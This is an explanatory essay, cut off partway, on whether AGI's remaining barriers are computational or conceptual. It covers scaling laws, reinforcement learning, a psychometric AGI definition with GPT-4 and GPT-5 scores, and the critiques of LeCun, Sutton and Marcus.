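# Whether the remaining barriers to artificial general intelligence are computational or conceptual

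## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches a capable human across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about what present systems need to reach that standard. Some think the barrier is computational, meaning that today's methods would produce AGI with more computing power, data and engineering. Others think it is conceptual, meaning that present systems lack some ability that computing power alone will not produce and that requires a new idea. The answer affects any forecast of when AGI will arrive, because a company can order chips years ahead but cannot plan when a discovery will happen.

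### How developers build and run a large model

The systems in dispute are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Almost all leading models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism computes how relevant the parts of an input are to one another.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, images or video. With text, the model takes a passage and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. The training program calculates the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The error is 0.69 if the model gave the right fragment a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1%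 chance. The model learns grammar and geography without anyone writing them into the weights, because they help it predict.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that developers use to train a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data or model size grows.

A pretrained model continues text, but the continuation may not do what a user asked. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a short history of the field, describes two uses of RL. OpenAI's InstructGPT used human preferences as the reward to make models follow instructions, and ChatGPT brought the result to the public in November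 2022. In 2024, the first reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, learned through RL to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Writing those steps takes computation each time somebody uses the model. This is called inference compute, as opposed to training compute, and o1 showed that using more of it could raise scores in mathematics and coding.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe models as then "frozen", unable to learn anything lasting from the people who use them. In use, a model has a context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. If a user explains a company's filing rules at the top of a session, the model can apply them as long as the explanation stays in the window. The rules are not available in a new session unless something outside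 the model has stored them.

That something is usually the harness, the software around the model. *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an engineer's article in Entrepreneur, lists its parts as prompt assembly, tool access, memory management and error recovery. A harness can save notes to a file and load them back into the context window a week later, so a system can remember things that aren't stored in the model's weights. It can also supply much of the system's problem-solving ability. The Decoder, in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, reported a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its testers already knew, with a harness they had built by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. So a claim about what "AI" can do needs to specify whether it concerns the model alone or the model with its harness.

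### How much depends on the definition

Part of the dispute depends on which definition of AGI is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. The report distinguishes this from two targets in a large survey of AI researchers, machines that outperform humans at every task and the full automation of labour. The survey's median dates for these were 2047 and 2116. Some of the 69-year difference arises because full automation requires deployment as well as capability. Some may come from wording, since the report notes that framing alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

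It also matters whether the definition of AGI includes physical skill. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, has built indicators of both robotic and cognitive capabilities as a way to track progress towards AGI. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, covers only freelance work that can be delivered as a file, such as architectural drawings, video or data analysis. If an AI system could do every job on such an index but could not clear a table, it would be a long way from AGI under a definition that includes manual work, and the critics who think that machines lack a grasp of the physical world would be right about what is missing. Under a purely cognitive definition, the same failure might not count at all.

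In spring 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* noted that the physicist who coined the term AGI and the chief executive of Nvidia had both recently said it was here. Leading models at the time scored below 1% on a new test of unfamiliar puzzles. The claims and the scores need not conflict, because people mean different things by AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly even considered defining it as $100 billion in profit.

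### A definition with a score attached

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to define AGI. They define it as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities ("versatility") and its skill in them ("proficiency"). To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. They took ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10%, adapted human test items for machines and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

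| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
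| Long-term memory storage | Lasting learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero on all three parts of long-term memory storage: linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of events, and remembering exact sequences. These parts test things most people do without noticing, such as recalling the ending of a draft somebody showed them yesterday or applying a format colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. The researchers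 regard long context windows as a workaround that hides the gap. A window can hold an entire codebase for an afternoon, but they think the method takes a lot of computation and does not work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

A model with full marks everywhere except memory storage would score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If models were scored that way, by their lowest ability instead of the sum, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. Equal weighting also heavily penalizes some weaknesses that hardly anyone would call a missing idea. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed, partly for slow reactions and slow use of a mouse pointer. "57% of the way to AGI" is therefore a loose description, and does not mean that 57% of the work is done.

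Hendrycks and colleagues also left motor skill and touch out of the framework on purpose, because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities from the psychological literature behind the theory, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities. Someone who believes that minds get their understanding through bodies will not accept separating the mind from the body in this way.

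*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several families of AGI definition, points out that psychologists validated these batteries on people, which cannot establish whether an adapted item measures the same property in a machine. It also finds it unclear whether performance on request is enough, and whether testers can fairly compare systems with different memory and tools. This matters most for memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a rival cognitive framework, assesses only how well a system keeps track of information over time and takes no position on how the system stores it. By that rule, a harness with a well-kept notes file should earn credit if it works. The framework counts failing to take in something new as a failure of learning, and losing it later as a failure of memory.

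All these scores date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' site for the framework still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard to track the industry's progress by this definition, but gave no new totals. The zero for storage is therefore a finding about those two models, and newer experiments are needed to determine whether it still holds.

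### Three sizes of advance

"Conceptual" is as hard to define as "AGI". Khoja, a co-author of the definition paper, and Hiscott offer a way to make it more precise by sorting advances into three sizes. Business as usual is incremental research and engineering, such as better data, faster code, or a larger training run. A standard breakthrough is a step on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as the arrival of pretrained transformers did.

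Reasoning models show why advances are hard to sort into "compute" or "ideas". They needed a new idea, that developers could train a model to work through a problem at length. But they were built with existing methods, transformers and reinforcement learning, and their benefit came largely through extra inference compute. Like a good deal of progress in the field, they were both a computational and a conceptual advance, because a new idea is often valuable for giving developers something useful to do with more compute. It makes more sense to place advances on a spectrum. At one end, a developer runs an existing training method with more compute. Further along come new training data and new rewards, then a new stage of training, and at the far end a network that learns in a quite different way.

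Long-term memory could fall at several points on that scale. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that keeps adjusting a model's weights in response to experience. If developers can make such a module work with existing tools, memory will look in retrospect like a standard breakthrough or less. If every version damages what the model knew before, the remedy may be a different kind of network. The sizes are rough because Khoja and Hiscott define each one by a single example, and it is much easier to judge how large a step was after somebody has taken it. Even so, evidence can help answer how large an advance a gap requires, which is mostly not true of whether the barrier is conceptual.

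Critics of present methods point to three gaps. First, they argue that models have a poor grasp of the physical world because they lack grounding, the connection between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for, and a good world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next or what an action will cause. Second, they say the models' reasoning does not carry over to problems unlike those in training. Third, they say models cannot reliably correct their mistakes or do continual learning, which means making lasting improvements from experience after deployment without losing earlier knowledge.

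Hendrycks and colleagues test for all of these but weight them very unevenly. Memory storage alone is worth ten points. Intuitive physics is tested by only one task, spotting implausible events in a video, which shares four points with several other tests of perception. A model could therefore score close to 100% without persuading a critic who considers physical understanding central.

People who hold the known-methods view expect present methods, scaled up and engineered further, to reach AGI. Those who hold the new-approach view think AGI needs a different architecture or a different way of learning. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, takes this view and lists six problems, including continual learning and generalization, on which it claims large language models have made no progress at all. Those who hold the few-breakthroughs view, which lies between the other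 two, expect AGI to need one or two standard breakthroughs on top of present methods. Khoja and Hiscott hold this view because they think memory needs one such breakthrough and the other gaps need only business as usual.

These views have to account for systems that are already very capable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a general move from generating content toward carrying out tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model. It operates computers and browsers, writes software and, by the company's own figures in *GPT-6 Astra*, scores 98% on the hardest tier of a benchmark of advanced mathematics. OpenAI credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as people intend). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model also laid out circuit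 boards in demonstrations, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may look back on it as the first AGI. Outside evaluators disagreed, partly because it scored 99.9% on one test of unfamiliar environments with a specialised harness and 62.7% with a neutral one.

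## The case that known methods and more compute are enough

People who hold the known-methods view see a system like GPT-6 Astra as another example of a pattern that runs through the history of AI. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known account of that history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The essay argues that general methods that can use more computation ultimately beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who treats the available computing power as fixed can improve a program mainly by adding knowledge to it, and this works for the length of a typical project. Soon afterward, far more computing power is available, and the programs that can use it pull ahead.

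His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible lines of play. This dismayed most researchers in the field, who had been trying to encode what people understand about the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with self-play, from which they learned how promising a position was. In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once designed detectors for edges and simple solids by hand, but have since replaced them with neural networks that learn their own detectors.

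Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only search and learning, which let a system make its own discoveries, and leave out what people have already discovered. He thinks the contents of minds, including ideas about space and objects, are too complex for anyone to write down.

People sometimes draw broader conclusions than these examples support. In each case, extra computation became useful only once somebody had a method that could use it, and self-play was an idea as much as a way of using compute. The vision networks still have some structure that people chose, such as convolution, which applies the same detector everywhere in an image. Chess and Go also have exact rules, so a program can play out any line and find out who won, which is impossible for most work. The essay never mentions large language models, and Sutton has since become a critic of them. His lesson is about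 which kind of method works best in the long run, and it doesn't establish that today's language models are that kind. The main evidence that they are comes from scaling laws.

### What the scaling laws predict

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of very different sizes and measured how well they predicted text. Researchers measure a model's size by its parameters, which are essentially its weights, and measure text in tokens, the fragments that a model reads and predicts. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When the model was the right size for the compute and had enough data, its average error per token followed a simple formula:

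L = (K / C)^0.050

L is the error, C is the training compute and K is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. With the team's value for K, a model trained with 8.64 × 10^19 operations has an error of 2.66, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 7%. Ten times the compute lowers the error to 2.37 and raises the probability to about 9%. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

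These are steeply diminishing returns, but they were so regular that the result encouraged people to build much larger models. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate what a large training run would achieve before paying for it. The network's design also mattered surprisingly little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the error of one with 48 narrower layers. This resembled Sutton's lesson, since details that researchers might have spent years on mattered less than scale.

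The formula cannot hold forever, because it eventually predicts an error of zero, and no one can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve had to flatten. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula, using results from more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

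Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the irreducible uncertainty in language itself, such as whether a character in a story will arrive on Tuesday or Thursday. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. The table applies the formula to both, and to an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data, which would take about a hundred times the compute.

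| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Chinchilla × 100 compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

A hundredfold increase in compute reduces the total error by only 6%, but it halves the part that can be reduced. Progress is therefore steady when measured against the lowest achievable error, even though the method seems to be running out of room when measured against zero. The exact figures deserve some caution, since the fitted formula puts the best model for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, well below the 70 billion of the model the team built. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data to re-examine the formula's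 constants and their confidence intervals.

Chinchilla also complicates the idea that compute is all that matters. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They traced much of the difference to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking weight changes during training) for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could do. Correcting this let a model a quarter of Gopher's size beat it. A better understanding of how to use compute therefore improved results considerably without requiring a new kind of network.

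### From lower error to wider ability

This matters for AGI because, on the known-methods view, predicting text requires much more than imitating style. Suppose a textbook describes a chemical reaction and the next token is the mass of the product. A model that has learned only which words tend to go together can guess that a number comes next, but to give the right number a high probability it has to work out the answer. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can improve further only by learning harder ones. OpenAI's Greg Brockman made a similar argument to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in April 2026, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, describing deep learning as a way for an AI to grasp the rules that generated its data and apply them in new contexts.

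The breadth of the data also matters. Dario Amodei, who co-authored the 2020 scaling paper and now runs Anthropic, recalled early evidence for this in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and could do tasks it had not been trained to do. When Amodei gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression.

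Critics reply that lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean greater ability, because the error is averaged over every token and a model can reduce it by learning more footballers' names. Kaplan and colleagues found that models which predicted their test text better also predicted books and Wikipedia better, but this is still prediction. A smooth curve is also weaker evidence of growing intelligence than it looks. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived a curve of the same form for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it and cannot reason about anything. They suggest that the curve may come partly from the statistics of language, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. They also note that first-principles explanations of scaling laws are still limited.

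Chinchilla provides some evidence against the objection, because it did better than Gopher on most of the many tasks on which Hoffmann and colleagues compared them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher, although the formula puts its prediction error less than 3% below Gopher's. Nobody could have calculated the 7 points from the 3%, and neither formula identifies a level of error at which a model would match a capable human. The objection therefore seems right if it means that scaling laws cannot forecast AGI, but wrong if it means that prediction error and ability are unrelated.

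### What advocates mean by scaling now

By 2026 the case no longer rested on making models bigger and training them on more text, and Amodei maintains that it never did. He told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute", that clever techniques matter little and only seven things matter much. These are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two factors concerning numerical stability. Predicting the next token is one such objective, and Amodei counts reaching a goal through reinforcement learning as another.

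Amodei says RL now shows the same pattern as pretraining. Other companies have published results from mathematics contests in which scores rise log-linearly with training, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, and he says Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks. This partly answers the complaint about prediction error, because solving a contest problem is an ability. But steady gains require exponentially more training. If ten times the training takes a model from 40% to 50%, the model will need a hundred times the original training to reach 60%. Amodei accepts this, and he cited these logarithmic returns to explain why an AI company might not want to raise the share of its computing power used for training from 50% to 70%.

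RL works best where a program can check the answer, so developers started with mathematics and coding. It can only reinforce attempts that pass, so pretraining still matters. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has about a 1% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts, while a model that succeeds once in 100 has a 63% chance. Brockman told Kantrowitz that improvements at each stage of training multiply, since a better pretrained model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes. He said OpenAI was extending RL to more open-ended work by having AI systems grade answers against a rubric, though he admitted that a poem is much harder to grade.

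Amodei compares the current stage of RL to the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. He argues that developers train models on thousands of tasks to produce a general skill, just as pretraining never needed to include every possible sentence. Much of the case depends on whether RL generalizes this way. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't, but he gives no figures, and Patel points out that there is no publicly known scaling law for RL. Amodei's remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

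The growing use of inference compute has also led developers to want smaller models. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^15 operations to write a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. About 420 million such chains would take as much compute as training Chinchilla did. Both RL and serving customers require a model to write huge numbers of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but that developers often go far beyond it to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

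The current case also rests on longer context windows. Amodei said that a million tokens can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read, and that models learn well from material in the window. He regarded extending the window as an engineering problem. He thought that broad training and learning inside the window might together be enough to produce what he called a "country of geniuses in a data center". He did not believe that AGI had already arrived, but he put the chance of such a system within ten years at 90% and had a hunch that it would take only one to three.

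He conceded that models need trillions of tokens of text and people do not, which suggests that people learn more efficiently. His explanation is that a model begins with random weights, while evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Pretraining would then take the place of part of evolution as well as part of childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone would be unfair. This explanation is plausible, but it shows only that the inefficiency might not matter.

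Brockman is more confident still. He told Kantrowitz that text-based models are "going to go to AGI" and estimated that OpenAI was 70–80% of the way there. He defined AGI fairly narrowly, as AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* notes that Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two of the field's most prominent researchers, dispute that language models alone will be enough.

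Amodei and Brockman have seen unpublished results, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they also run companies that depend on investors believing them. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said such companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off" (Fortune, 2025).

It is also unclear what would count against their view. In September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it was a detail whether a system's memory sits in its weights or in a file of notes, and whether the system is a transformer. He added that progress looks like a smooth exponential from a distance and like a series of paradigm shifts up close. If advocates count paradigm shifts as part of scaling, almost any future success will confirm their view. Amodei's seven factors have a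 similar problem, because they include the training objective, and a new objective is the kind of idea that some critics say is missing. The view is most informative in its stricter form, in which transformers, next-token prediction and RL are enough and the rest is engineering.

### Barriers that fell

Another argument for the known-methods view is inductive. Amodei reminded Patel that people used to say language models could handle syntax but not meaning, and later that they could not reason. Then the models became very good at code and mathematics. He thinks supposed barriers have tended to disappear as training grew, and that continual learning may turn out not to be a barrier either. He does consider the need for data a real barrier.

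A list like this is easy to compile in hindsight, by remembering the barriers that fell and forgetting the rest. Patel drew a different lesson from the same history. In 2023 Amodei had told him that within three years a model might be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true, but he had expected such a system to be able to automate large parts of office work, and it could not. People then noticed that it failed to learn on the job, a problem few had been discussing. By this reasoning, solving continual learning will reveal another gap. Both inductions can be correct, since barriers can keep falling while new ones appear, so we cannot infer from this history how many are left.

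A list of problems drawn up in advance would be better evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, has a list of eight, and he wrote that he had not seen a principled solution to any of them. But Marcus himself judges whether they have been solved, and a model can become far better at something without anyone having solved it in principle. Even when both sides agree that a model has improved, they may disagree about why. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem relayed Marcus's first reaction to GPT-6 Astra. Marcus thought the model looked like a genuine advance, and he felt vindicated because it built explicit symbolic models of the world, as he had urged for nearly a decade. An advocate of scaling could argue that the same behaviour emerged from more training.

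The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues took from psychology make a fairer list, because neither side chose them. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose on seven of the ten, but not on speed or either of the two long-term memory abilities. That is a good record for known methods, though developers changed their training methods as well as their compute between the two models, and critics would have expected the flat memory scores. Amodei has also made a prediction that can be checked against later results. In February 2026 he said that within a year or two models might do all of a software engineer's work, including setting the technical direction.

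## The case that a new approach is needed

People who think a new approach is needed doubt that predictions like Amodei's will come true without a change in how machines learn, but they disagree about what has to change. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a usable model of the world. Richard Sutton thinks they don't learn from their own experience. Gary Marcus thinks they need explicit symbols and rules. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, thinks the field has confused skill with intelligence. People often treat these as one argument, although each would mean building a different kind of machine.

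Cognitive scientists had made much of the case before large language models became prominent. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that the neural networks of the time recognized patterns, whereas people build causal models that explain what they see. They wanted machines to have something like an infant's intuitive physics and psychology, and to combine familiar parts into new ideas. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. Someone who knows the game can immediately try for the lowest possible score. A network trained to maximize the score would need retraining to do this, because it has learned which moves raise the score without learning how the game works.

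### LeCun: a model of the world

LeCun thinks intelligence depends on predicting what will happen without predicting every detail, and that training a system to predict words or pixels doesn't produce this ability. For example, someone who sees a glass slipping off a tray knows that it will fall and probably break, but can't say where each piece will land.

*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) explains why the method that works for text is hard to apply to video. A language model can assign a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model trained to make a single prediction reduces its error by averaging the possible outcomes. For example, a pencil balanced on its point might fall left or right, and the average of those outcomes is a blurred image that never occurs in reality.

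LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of what comes next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, sets out the calculation. First, a network called the encoder turns the current observation into a list of numbers, its embedding. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, and its embedding often has only about 1,024. A second network, the predictor, takes this embedding and an action, such as moving a robot's arm to the left, and calculates what the next embedding should be:

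predicted next embedding = M(current embedding, action, noise)

M is the predictor, and the noise represents what the system can't predict. The encoder then processes the actual next observation, and training adjusts the networks to make the predicted and actual embeddings more alike. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce the image, the encoder can omit unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves behind the robot.

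This method fails if the encoder gives every image the same embedding, because the predictor will always be right and the system will have learned nothing. One way to prevent this collapse is to calculate the target with a separate copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the encoder's earlier weights. Another is to penalize embeddings that don't vary enough. *Human-JEPA* (2026) lists LeJEPA and LeWorldModel as recent designs that simplify the second method. It also lists versions of JEPA for video, audio and three-dimensional scenes.

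Once trained, the predictor can help a system plan. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. The system encodes what its camera sees now and an image of the cup on the shelf. It then runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor and calculates how far the final state of each would be from the goal. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, then looks and plans again. Engineers already use this procedure, called model-predictive control, with models they write by hand as equations, whereas in LeCun's design the system learns the model.

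Dawid and LeCun describe several other parts of LeCun's full design. A cost module combines built-in drives, comparable to pain or hunger, with a trainable critic that estimates future costs. A short-term memory stores recent states, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task. LeCun also wants to stack predictors in a hierarchy, so that a high level can plan to leave the building while a lower level plans how to turn the door handle.

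Some of the original criticisms have weakened since 2023. Video generators now produce sharp pictures because they sample one possible outcome instead of averaging them all. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) acknowledges these results but objects that such systems must model every pixel, including irrelevant ones, which takes a lot of computation. This objection supports LeCun's case much less, because it implies that pixel prediction is inefficient but not impossible, and inefficiency is a computational barrier. Dawid and LeCun also complained that most systems perform a fixed number of steps between input and output and therefore can't reason or plan. Reasoning models have since removed that limit on the number of steps.

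LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that the company planned to build world models that understand physics and have persistent memory. Its announcement, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), says it is developing models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore the unpredictable parts. There is some early evidence that this can work. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind built by Meta, moved objects it had not seen before, but that such planning is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. Supporters hope that the same approach will eventually predict the effects of a business decision as well as those of a push, but this is a much larger step than going from familiar objects to new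 ones.

LeCun has conceded that language models are useful, but not that they lead to human-level intelligence. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that there was clearly a market for them, though Gamble's fund has a stake in AMI Labs. At a summit in 2026, he granted that they can write code and pass the bar exam. He called them "completely useless" for signals such as industrial video, as French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reported, and gave the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars as evidence. These examples matter much less under a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks. LeCun doesn't use the term himself, because he considers human intelligence quite specialized, as he explained in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

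### Sutton: learning from experience

Language models use enormous amounts of computation, like the methods Sutton recommended in his 2019 essay, but he criticizes them because they get their knowledge from things people have written. He thinks a mind needs a goal and has to learn by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A model trained on a thousand bicycle repair guides has learned what people say about bicycles, but its weights don't change if it gives a cyclist bad advice and the wheel comes off.

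Developers use reinforcement learning, which can give a model feedback on whether its code runs. But this training normally uses tasks that developers have chosen, and it stops before the model is released. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton says people once didn't need the phrase "continual learning" because all learning was continual.

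He and Javed, his former student, support this with their big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world and has to keep updating its approximation. The hypothesis goes further than the familiar point that knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, because a small agent can benefit from continual learning even in a world that never changes.

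Suppose the world is the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 10, and an agent can represent only straight lines. The best single line for the whole curve is wrong by as much as 12.5. If the agent instead moves along the curve and fits a new line to each interval of length 1, its error never exceeds 0.125. The maximum error is a hundred times smaller, with the same agent and the same curve, because the agent uses its limited capacity on the part of the world it is in.

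People who hold the known-methods view can reply that a context window similarly adapts a fixed model to the situation at hand. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how large a fixed model must be to do most human work. It does explain why Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". On their view, a simulator or another model can generate unlimited examples, but only of a world much simpler than the real one.

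The two have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a 2025 talk, Sutton presented a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An agent finds features of its situation, such as being near a door, and sets itself the subtask of reaching one. It learns a way of acting, called an option, that achieves the subtask, and then learns what usually follows from using it. It can then plan a route from door to door instead of one step at a time. By repeating this process, the agent can build more abstract plans from the options it already has.

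Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Much of this goal depends on whether large networks can keep learning without damaging what they already know. Sutton calls such forgetting "totally curable". Real experience is also slow to collect and sometimes dangerous. Dawid and LeCun point out that reinforcement learning works well for games because a program can play many at once, whereas a wrong action in a car can kill someone.

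Sutton now says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. This is milder than "dead end", the phrase Patel used in the title of his 2025 interview with Sutton, but Sutton still thinks most of intelligence has to come from something other than language models.

### Marcus: symbols and rules

Marcus's main argument predates modern language models. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers. If the network is trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and is then given an odd number, it copies the other digits but puts 0 at the end. This happens because it has a separate output for each digit, and the last one never had to produce a 1 during training. A person who sees the same examples will usually infer that the output equals the input, whatever the input is. Marcus describes this rule as an operation over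 variables and thinks minds need a way to represent such rules explicitly.

The example is weaker evidence about modern transformers, whose attention mechanism can copy a token from one place to another. Marcus claims more broadly that networks do well near their training data and become unreliable further away, and that adding data moves the boundary without removing it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a related argument in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He says current methods train large feedforward circuits, in which data passes through a fixed series of steps, and that these circuits represent some concepts very inefficiently. In the board game Go, for example, adjacent stones of one colour form a group. A short program can find a group of any size by moving repeatedly from each stone to its neighbours,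 but a circuit with a fixed number of steps can follow the chain only so far. Russell thinks such gaps explain why ordinary players can beat Go programs that people had considered superhuman. Reasoning models can take more steps, so his argument applies most directly to models that answer immediately.

Marcus's remedy is a neurosymbolic system, which combines a neural network with a program that manipulates symbols by exact rules. Suppose a company wants to know whether Ana may approve Carla's expenses. The network reads the staff emails and turns them into statements such as "Ana manages Ben" and "Ben manages Carla". The symbolic program has a rule that anyone who manages a person's manager may approve that person's expenses, so it concludes that Ana may approve Carla's. It applies the rule correctly to any three people, including new employees, and can show how it reached the answer.

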